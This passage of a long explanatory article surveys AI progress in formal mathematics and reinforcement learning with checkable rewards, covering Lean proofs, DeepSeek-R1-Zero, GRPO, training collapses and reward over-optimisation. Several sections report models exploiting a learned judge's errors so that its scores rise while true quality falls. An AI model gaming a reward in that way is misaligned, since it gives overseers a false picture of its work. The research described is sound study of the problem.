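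General language models advanced at the same time. Another participant in the discussion with Wieser points out that DeepMind used Gemini without Lean for the 2025 IMO. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies.

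OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, Quanta Magazine reports. The agents showed that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, some with Lean proofs.

On 26 October both OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's method needs about

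2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a factor that grows far more slowly. Because √log n eventually outgrows log log n, the exponent falls below cn for any c, however small. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that two researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

AlphaProof uses Lean at every step of its search, but in these results Lean was used after the search. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model found the arguments for about $2,000 worth of computing in total, at the company's usual prices. People wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated them into Lean. Translating and checking the Navier-Stokes proof took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

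The companies have published little about how they trained these models. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, but gives no details of the model's training. The companies may have trained the models on Lean proofs, problems with known answers, both, or something else. Finishing the work with a Lean proof is no evidence that a model gained its ability from a loop like AlphaProof's.

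### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. Someone who writes an ordinary formula with a minus sign may therefore state a different theorem without noticing. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. Gasarch considers such mistakes a bigger risk than bugs in Lean, and mentions a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that disputes whether one formalisation matches the proof in ordinary language.

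Mistranslation does little harm during AlphaProof's training, but it matters when people want to know whether a particular theorem is true. They can check the formal statement without reading the proof. For OpenAI's ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, this means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument. Szeider checked the statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean statement sets a slightly higher limit on the number of steps than OpenAI's paper does, but one still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

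In Anthropic's case, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the models that wrote the proof reviewed it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The kernel still guarantees that the Lean proof is logically valid, but the models that checked whether it matches the printed version may misunderstand the proof in the same ways as the models that wrote it.

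Formal proof can also take a lot of work on steps that people consider obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a classic proof about randomised algorithms. A model could formalise the clever probabilistic part without much trouble. The claim that a computer can carry out a few simple operations quickly was much harder to formalise, though the blog's earlier account of the proof had not mentioned it. A prover that learns only from Lean will get little practice in fields where such details take far more work than the main ideas.

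### Problems at the right difficulty

Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that even OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. To keep learning, a prover needs problems it solves sometimes but not always. Generating variants of a target problem, as AlphaProof does, is one way to get them, but it requires a target problem to start from.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trained a language model to write conjectures as well as prove them. The model proposes statements related to theorems it has seen, then tries to prove each one several times, and Lean checks the attempts. Training favours conjectures that the model proves only occasionally. As the model gets better at proving, those conjectures become easy, so it has to write harder ones. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in a large collection of competition-style problems, whereas the best earlier result from expert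 iteration on a fixed set of problems was 13.2%.

A conjecture's difficulty is easy to measure from the prover's success rate, but a difficult conjecture may interest no one. Lean accepts any correct proof, even if the theorem is pointless. Chen and colleagues therefore separate checking a result from choosing which results are worth checking, and their ranking of checkers addresses only the first problem.

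The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates how much of a theorem's value lies outside the proof. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's method that achieves the announced speed tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The method is therefore useless in practice, but the result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, an expert in quantum computing, discusses another of OpenAI's autumn proofs, which answers a question in that field. Yuen found the key ideas deep in the paper presenting the proof, with nothing to mark them as important, and wrote that the accompanying Lean proof gave no understanding of why the theorem holds.

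## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: learning to reason from answers that can be checked

AlphaProof learned from a checker that accepts or rejects every step of a proof. Most problems have only a known answer, or a set of tests that a program should pass. Researchers call a reward that a fixed procedure computes from these a verifiable reward, and it does not depend on how the model reached its answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such rewards had nevertheless turned a general language model into a strong solver of competition mathematics.

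### STaR: keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They started with the 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J, about ten worked examples, and thousands of questions with answers but no worked solutions. In each round, the model wrote a solution to every question, and a program kept the solutions that ended in the right answer. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on these, and that copy wrote the solutions for the next round.

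The loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data. To prevent this, the program gave the model the right answer as a hint for each question it had missed and asked for a solution that led to that answer. If the solution reached it, the program added the solution to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. On addition problems, hints let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, instead of having to master one length before making progress on the next. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round with hints.

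On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. OpenAI's GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. On school word problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

The checker in STaR accepts a lucky guess along with whatever bad reasoning came before it, and random guessing is right on a fifth of five-choice questions. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied solutions to collect more right answers, but more of those answers came from wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps degenerated into nonsense. The loop also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. It failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

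### The base model and its rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek later revised for publication in *Nature*, describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. R1 also went through several other kinds of training.

Both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero therefore did not start from nothing. DeepSeek says this material enabled the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

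The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with a key or ran the model's code against tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also avoided using models as judges for reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit a judge's errors in long training runs.

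### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and answer i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers an answer's probability.

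| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer is reinforced most strongly when it is the only correct one in its group. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them, because no answer's reward differs from the group's mean reward. For the same reason, the format reward stops having an effect once every answer has the right format.

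Let ρ be the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO adjusts the model to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D.

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A right answer therefore earns no further credit once it has become 1 + ε times as probable as when the model wrote it. D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. The clipping and the penalty both limit the size of the correction, as a small k does in the thermostat example. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move a long way over the whole run.

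An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is hard when the model may later start again to correct a mistake. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning.

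### Scores and answer length

At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, its pass@1 (accuracy with a single answer per problem) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy to 86.7%, much higher than the average human contestant's.

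The AIME problems were public before DeepSeek finished collecting the base model's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but this does not catch paraphrases. R1-Zero's 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is better evidence, because that contest took place after collection ended in July 2024.

The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. Some of the increase in these words may come from the answers being longer.

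Accuracy and answer length also depend on the length limit that researchers set. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, and both jumped. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters. When the limit went from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%, before both levelled off.

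### What R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went through four stages:

1. It trained the base model on several thousand readable solutions. Most of the raw material came from R1-Zero, and people and another model rewrote it in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
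3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on all of them.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time adding judges for helpfulness and safety.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
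| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

Making the output more readable lowered some scores. The AIME score fell 19 points in Stage 1 and recovered with later training, but the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

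When training against the helpfulness judge in stage 4 went on for too long, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. To limit this problem, which it had avoided in R1-Zero, DeepSeek used the judges only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

### Does training add ability or only sharpen it?

A rise in pass@1 from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally, which is called sharpening. Pass@k with a large k can help to tell these apart, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the base model's k attempts is correct.

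Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew to tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

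In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

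The last 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and they lowered pass@256 by 4 points. The trained model still scored far below the 69% that the base model reached with 256 attempts, so it had plenty of room to become more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

Results on individual problems are consistent with this. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

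Lucky guesses could have helped the base models. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, they found at least one valid solution for five of six problems that the base model had answered correctly, and for four of six that the trained model had answered correctly. Luck is less of a concern for the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

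They also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. A model trained on solutions from the much stronger R1 did better than its base model at every k, so a small model can learn to solve more problems when trained on another model's solutions.

AlphaGo Zero went beyond what its starting network could do. Yue and colleagues explain the contrast with language models by pointing to the far larger search space of language, where almost any answer unlike the base model's usual ones is nonsense and earns no reward. GRPO also has no tree search to improve on the model's own choices, so it can only reinforce or discourage answers that the model wrote unaided.

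The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a model with no chance of giving a correct answer cannot improve, which is the limit described in the first section. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on how many attempts the model can make during training and whether anything can make a rare correct answer more likely.

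### How sharpening can make new problems solvable

Suppose a solution has 50 steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes 7.7%, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, yet it can now solve a problem that was out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument and calls the exponential decline in the chance of success as steps are added a multiplicative barrier.

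In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also respond directly to the claim that training narrows a model's reach. They argue that standard training mostly uses problems on which pass@256 has almost no room to improve. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is effectively 1. Further training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few solutions, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

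Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, on the same problems 20 times. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. GRPO would provide no training signal from such groups, but a reward of −1 for wrong answers can still shift probability from those answers to others.

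After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number of others. This is weaker evidence of new ability than the result from training only on failures. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail it 256 times in a row, and then has a 23% chance of solving it in the next 256 attempts even if the model has not changed.

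The results of Yue and colleagues partly support the overtraining explanation. They compared six training algorithms on the same problems, and at pass@256 three ended slightly above the base model and three slightly below. The clear losses appeared with longer training.

### A puzzle the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence of new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented puzzles based on the mechanics of *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by patterns of coloured tape, and designed a programming language for the solutions that no model could have seen before. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each.

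Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every program in every group was wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test, but the model was now close enough to a full solution to succeed occasionally. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed all tests. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, until the model found the key strategy and quickly reached 100% on 100 new puzzles of the same family.

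Each step produced 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in a thousand would yield about three correct programs every four steps. GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage and can build on it. Partial credit mattered because it made successes common enough to occur and gave the model more information per attempt than a single pass or fail.

In related tests, trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and new combinations of skills, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a project that trained a model for longer than usual and widened the range of letter puzzles it could solve, an area where its base model was weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can also enable a model to solve problems its base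 model cannot.

Later work mostly treats the two outcomes as compatible. The survey on reward modelling concludes that training sharpens the base model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) separates three tasks that a single reward for right answers combines: preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. Most of its method's benefit came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) added evidence for sharpening by finding that, in arithmetic, training changed which outputs the models favoured but not how they internally represented reasoning errors.

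### Models that improve under random rewards

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models generally did not benefit in this way.

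With random rewards, each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping in GRPO, which breaks this symmetry in favour of answers the model was already likely to give. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out computer code without running it, and is more accurate when it does. During training, the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%. Training may also improve scores by bringing out memorised solutions to public test problems.

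A gain on a Qwen2.5 model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the experiment also includes a run with random rewards or a model from another family. The model in the first section that improved to 72% with 40% of its rewards reversed was also a Qwen2.5 model, so other models may not be as tolerant of reward errors.

The problem affects both sides of the dispute. Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 models, in which useful habits may have been unusually easy to bring out, but they also found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The overtraining experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The *Manufactoria* result is less vulnerable, since the model had no successful habit to begin with and failed to learn from the ordinary reward.

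### How gains grow with computing power

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000 for R1-Zero and $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. These figures exclude the cost of training the base model.

More training on the same problems soon brings diminishing returns, as the experiments with Qwen models show. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the pattern in experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. They found that a model's success rate R after an amount of computation C follows an S-shaped curve:

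R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, three times C_mid gives 75% of the possible gain and nine times gives 90%. Many details of the training recipe changed only how fast a run approached its ceiling, but some, such as model size, changed the ceiling. The early part of a stable run predicted the rest well, up to 100,000 chip-hours. But the curve describes success on problems like those in training. It does not predict the late collapses that occur in some runs, or pass@256, which can fall while the success rate rises.

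### Beyond mathematics and code

DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning problems that included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, as well as mathematics and code. Yue and colleagues studied the method on geometry problems with diagrams, and *AGPO* (2026) describes a version that the Chinese retailer JD used to judge whether search advertisements are relevant. In all these tasks, a program can check the answer against a known result.

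The scores of R1-Zero and R1 date from January 2025, when R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 79.2%). Language models have since gone beyond school competitions, as the autumn 2026 research results in the previous section show. The companies have not published enough to determine how much of that progress came from verifiable rewards.

Chen and colleagues report in their July 2026 survey that self-training degrades when no program can check the answers. DeepSeek had no reliable reward for writing, so it relied on human-made examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

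A reliable checker can also be too slow. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real-world software problems, R1 solved 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model. DeepSeek did not consider this a huge improvement, and says it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because testing took so long. The company suggests future systems could check their answers with real chemical or biological experiments, but R1-Zero needed 5.3 million checked answers, far more than a laboratory could test one by one.

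## A training run that improved and then collapsed, and three ways to control it

Even when a program can check every answer correctly, a model can improve and then lose everything it gained. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems, rewarding a solution only if it passed every test. In one 200-step diagnostic run, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero.

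### What went wrong in the 200-step run

A faulty checker would not explain the fall. When a model learns to exploit a checker's errors, its reward rises while its real accuracy drops. In this run, pass@1 is the share of programs that earned the reward, so the reward dropped too. The model also did not forget one task while learning another, since the problems came from the same pool throughout.

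Lin's explanation is that training first strengthened useful habits the model already had, then narrowed it to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards, weakening its broader programming ability. This is an interpretation, because Lin did not track the variety of the model's programs during the run. Overly large updates, like a high k in the thermostat example, could also make performance rise and then collapse. But an early version of one of Lin's controllers halved the learning rate after each collapse, and its three runs ended at an average of 12.1%, compared with 24.2% with no control.

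The fall is more certain than its size. Each reading of pass@1 comes from 16 programs for a single randomly chosen problem, so a reading can be high because the problem happened to be easy. The 25% and 81% readings match 4 and 13 passing programs out of 16. Lin also restarted training for 20 steps from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at steps 50 and 150. The two restarts had similar averages over those 20 steps, 27% from step 50 and 24% from step 150, even though the first ended at 81% and the second at 0%.

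### Three controllers

For the main experiment, Lin split training into ten campaigns of 20 steps, each continuing from the one before. The basic version used REINFORCE, which raises the probability of answers in proportion to their reward. Lin compared three ways to keep the model from collapsing:

- **A memory between campaigns**, called CARE, compares the last pass rate in a campaign with the best one. After a large drop it goes back to the best checkpoint and shortens the next campaign.
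- **An early stop** also continues from the best checkpoint. It ends the next campaign three steps after the point at which the previous one peaked, within set limits.
- **A changed update rule**, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, at every training step.

Information reaches the memory too late to prevent a collapse, though the memory can discard the damaged model afterward. In the uncontrolled runs with the 7B model, the collapse typically began around step 17 of 20, and 78% of the drop came in a single step. The early stop can prevent the damage, but only if the next campaign peaks at about the same step as the last. GRPO acts immediately, but it compares answers only within a group and does not track whether the model is getting worse.

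The table gives average pass@1 at the end of the ten campaigns:

| Control | 7B model | 95% confidence interval | Runs (7B) | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 | 4.9% |
| Memory | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 | 9.5% |
| Early stop | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 | 8.2% |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 | 6.8% |
| GRPO and memory | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 | 4.7% |
| GRPO and early stop | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 | – |

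With the 3B model, the memory did better than no control in four of five matched pairs of runs, and the confidence interval for the average difference, 0.4 to 8.9 points, excludes zero. With the 7B model, the memory made no clear difference, while the early stop and GRPO each nearly doubled the final score. The intervals based on three runs probably understate the uncertainty, because Lin computed them by resampling the results, and an average of resampled results can't fall outside the range of the original runs.

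More of the gains carried over to later campaigns with GRPO than with REINFORCE, but the gap between the best and last readings in a campaign was almost as large (16.5 points against 17.6). Adding the early stop seemed likely to help, because it could recover some of what each campaign lost after its peak. The combination beat GRPO alone in two of three runs, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third run reached 65% in its seventh campaign and was still at about 33% after the ninth, but it fell from 35% to zero in the tenth and last campaign, so there was no later campaign in which to return to the better checkpoint.

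All the 7B averages in the table are below the 25.0% that the untrained model scored on a held-out test. On this comparison, the controllers reduced the harm from training but did not make it worthwhile. However, the results depend on the test used. After five uncontrolled campaigns, 7B models averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another, although an untrained 32B model scored about the same on both (37.7% and 34.2%). Noise also explains some of the gap between best and last readings, because the highest of 20 noisy readings will usually exceed the last even if the model has not changed.

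### Stopping when a round brings nothing new

Lin's controllers wait for the score to fall or respond to individual answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, instead measure how much new content each round of training data contains. They train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the new ones. For a text x of |x| tokens, the prediction cost is

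ℓ(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x),

where P(x) is the probability the small model gives the text. The information gain of round t is

C_t = average cost of round t − average cost of round t−1,

with the same small model scoring both rounds. If it typically gives each token of the old text a probability of 50% and each token of the new text 40%, the costs are 0.69 and 0.92, and the gain is about 0.22. If the two rounds have the same mix of texts, the gain is zero however poor the small model is, because its errors cancel.

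For a small model that fits the previous round perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds (how much their distributions differ) plus the change in entropy, a measure of variety. A round that differs from the last but is less varied can therefore have a zero or negative gain. The stopping rule, part of a system called ATRI, ends training once the gain has been below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

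Wang and colleagues demonstrate the measure on a 15-round run that they introduce as R-Zero, a loop in which a model writes its own problems. Their appendix describes the run as a simpler loop of their own, which compares answers with known correct ones. The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem, in 8 attempts |
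|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

As in Lin's run, accuracy fell even though the checker had the right answers. In this run, the number of distinct correct solutions nearly halved after round 4, which is direct evidence of narrowing. The variation in rewards, the randomness of the model's choices and two measures of text variety gave no clear warning.

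Across six training methods, the rule chose checkpoints that averaged 46.3% on mathematics problems, compared with 39.0% after round 15. Ordinary early stopping, which tests each checkpoint on held-out problems, did slightly better at 47.0%. In this comparison, R-Zero peaked at 48.7% in round 9, and the rule chose round 8, which scored 47.9%. Unlike early stopping, the rule needs no held-out problems with known answers, and it adds only about 2% to the computation.

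The warning can also come late. When training switched from mathematics to programming and the small model had learned only from mathematics, the warning came two rounds after the peak. Retraining the small model on the first round of programming moved the warning to one round before the peak. A more basic limitation is that the gain measures novelty, not correctness, so a loop that kept producing new kinds of mistakes could score well. Wang and colleagues did not test the rule with a learned judge, whose errors could reward such mistakes.

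### Drift penalties and over-optimised rewards

A learned judge's scores can keep rising while the true quality falls, as they did late in R1's training, a problem that Lin's experiment did not have. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true score for every answer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter judge instead. They trained smaller judges on this judge's preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller judges' scores.

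The large judge's score, which counted as the truth, first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, so that d measures how far the model has moved. The true gain in reward, R, followed

R = d(α − βd)

when they took the best of n answers according to the smaller judge, and

R = d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the judge's errors cancel the improvement. For the best of n answers, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β would therefore double both the distance the model can usefully move and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

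The standard precaution is a drift penalty, like the one in GRPO, for moving away from a reference copy of the model. In this experiment, the true score at a given distance from the reference copy was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A drift penalty acts at every step, but it measures only distance, so it discourages good changes as well as bad ones.

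How far the model should move depends on how much the judge has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread in answer quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit on the gain, but it gives the model more room to exploit the judge's errors. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about 24%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, true quality grew at close to the predicted rate.

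Drift penalties did not prevent the collapse in Lin's experiment, where the checker was a set of tests. In a separate experiment with 50-step campaigns, pass@1 ended the first campaign at 7% with a fixed penalty and 6% without one. After three campaigns, it was 8% with the penalty and 22% without. Lin suggests that the penalty made recovery harder because each new campaign used the damaged model from the previous one as its reference. These are single noisy readings, but they show no benefit from the penalty.

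### Controlling the policy's randomness

Another common control acts on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities p,

H = −Σ p log p.

If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, H is only 0.06, and the model will rarely try the other. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it raises the probability of answers that already succeed. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a blog post on experiments with 11 models, reports that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The test score R closely followed

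R = −a·e^H + b,

with constants a and b for each model. As H approaches zero, R approaches a ceiling of b − a, so a model that uses up its randomness early has little room left to improve.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists several remedies. One adds a reward for entropy, and another loosens the upper limit on how much an update can raise an answer's probability, which lets rare successes become more common. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* that the limits in GRPO's clip function already affect entropy. Limiting the updates that make bad answers less likely raises entropy, and limiting those that make good answers more likely lowers it.

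Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, used a controller of the kind found in many industrial machines. At each step t it computes

α_t = K_p(H_t − H_target) + K_i Σ(H_k − H_target),

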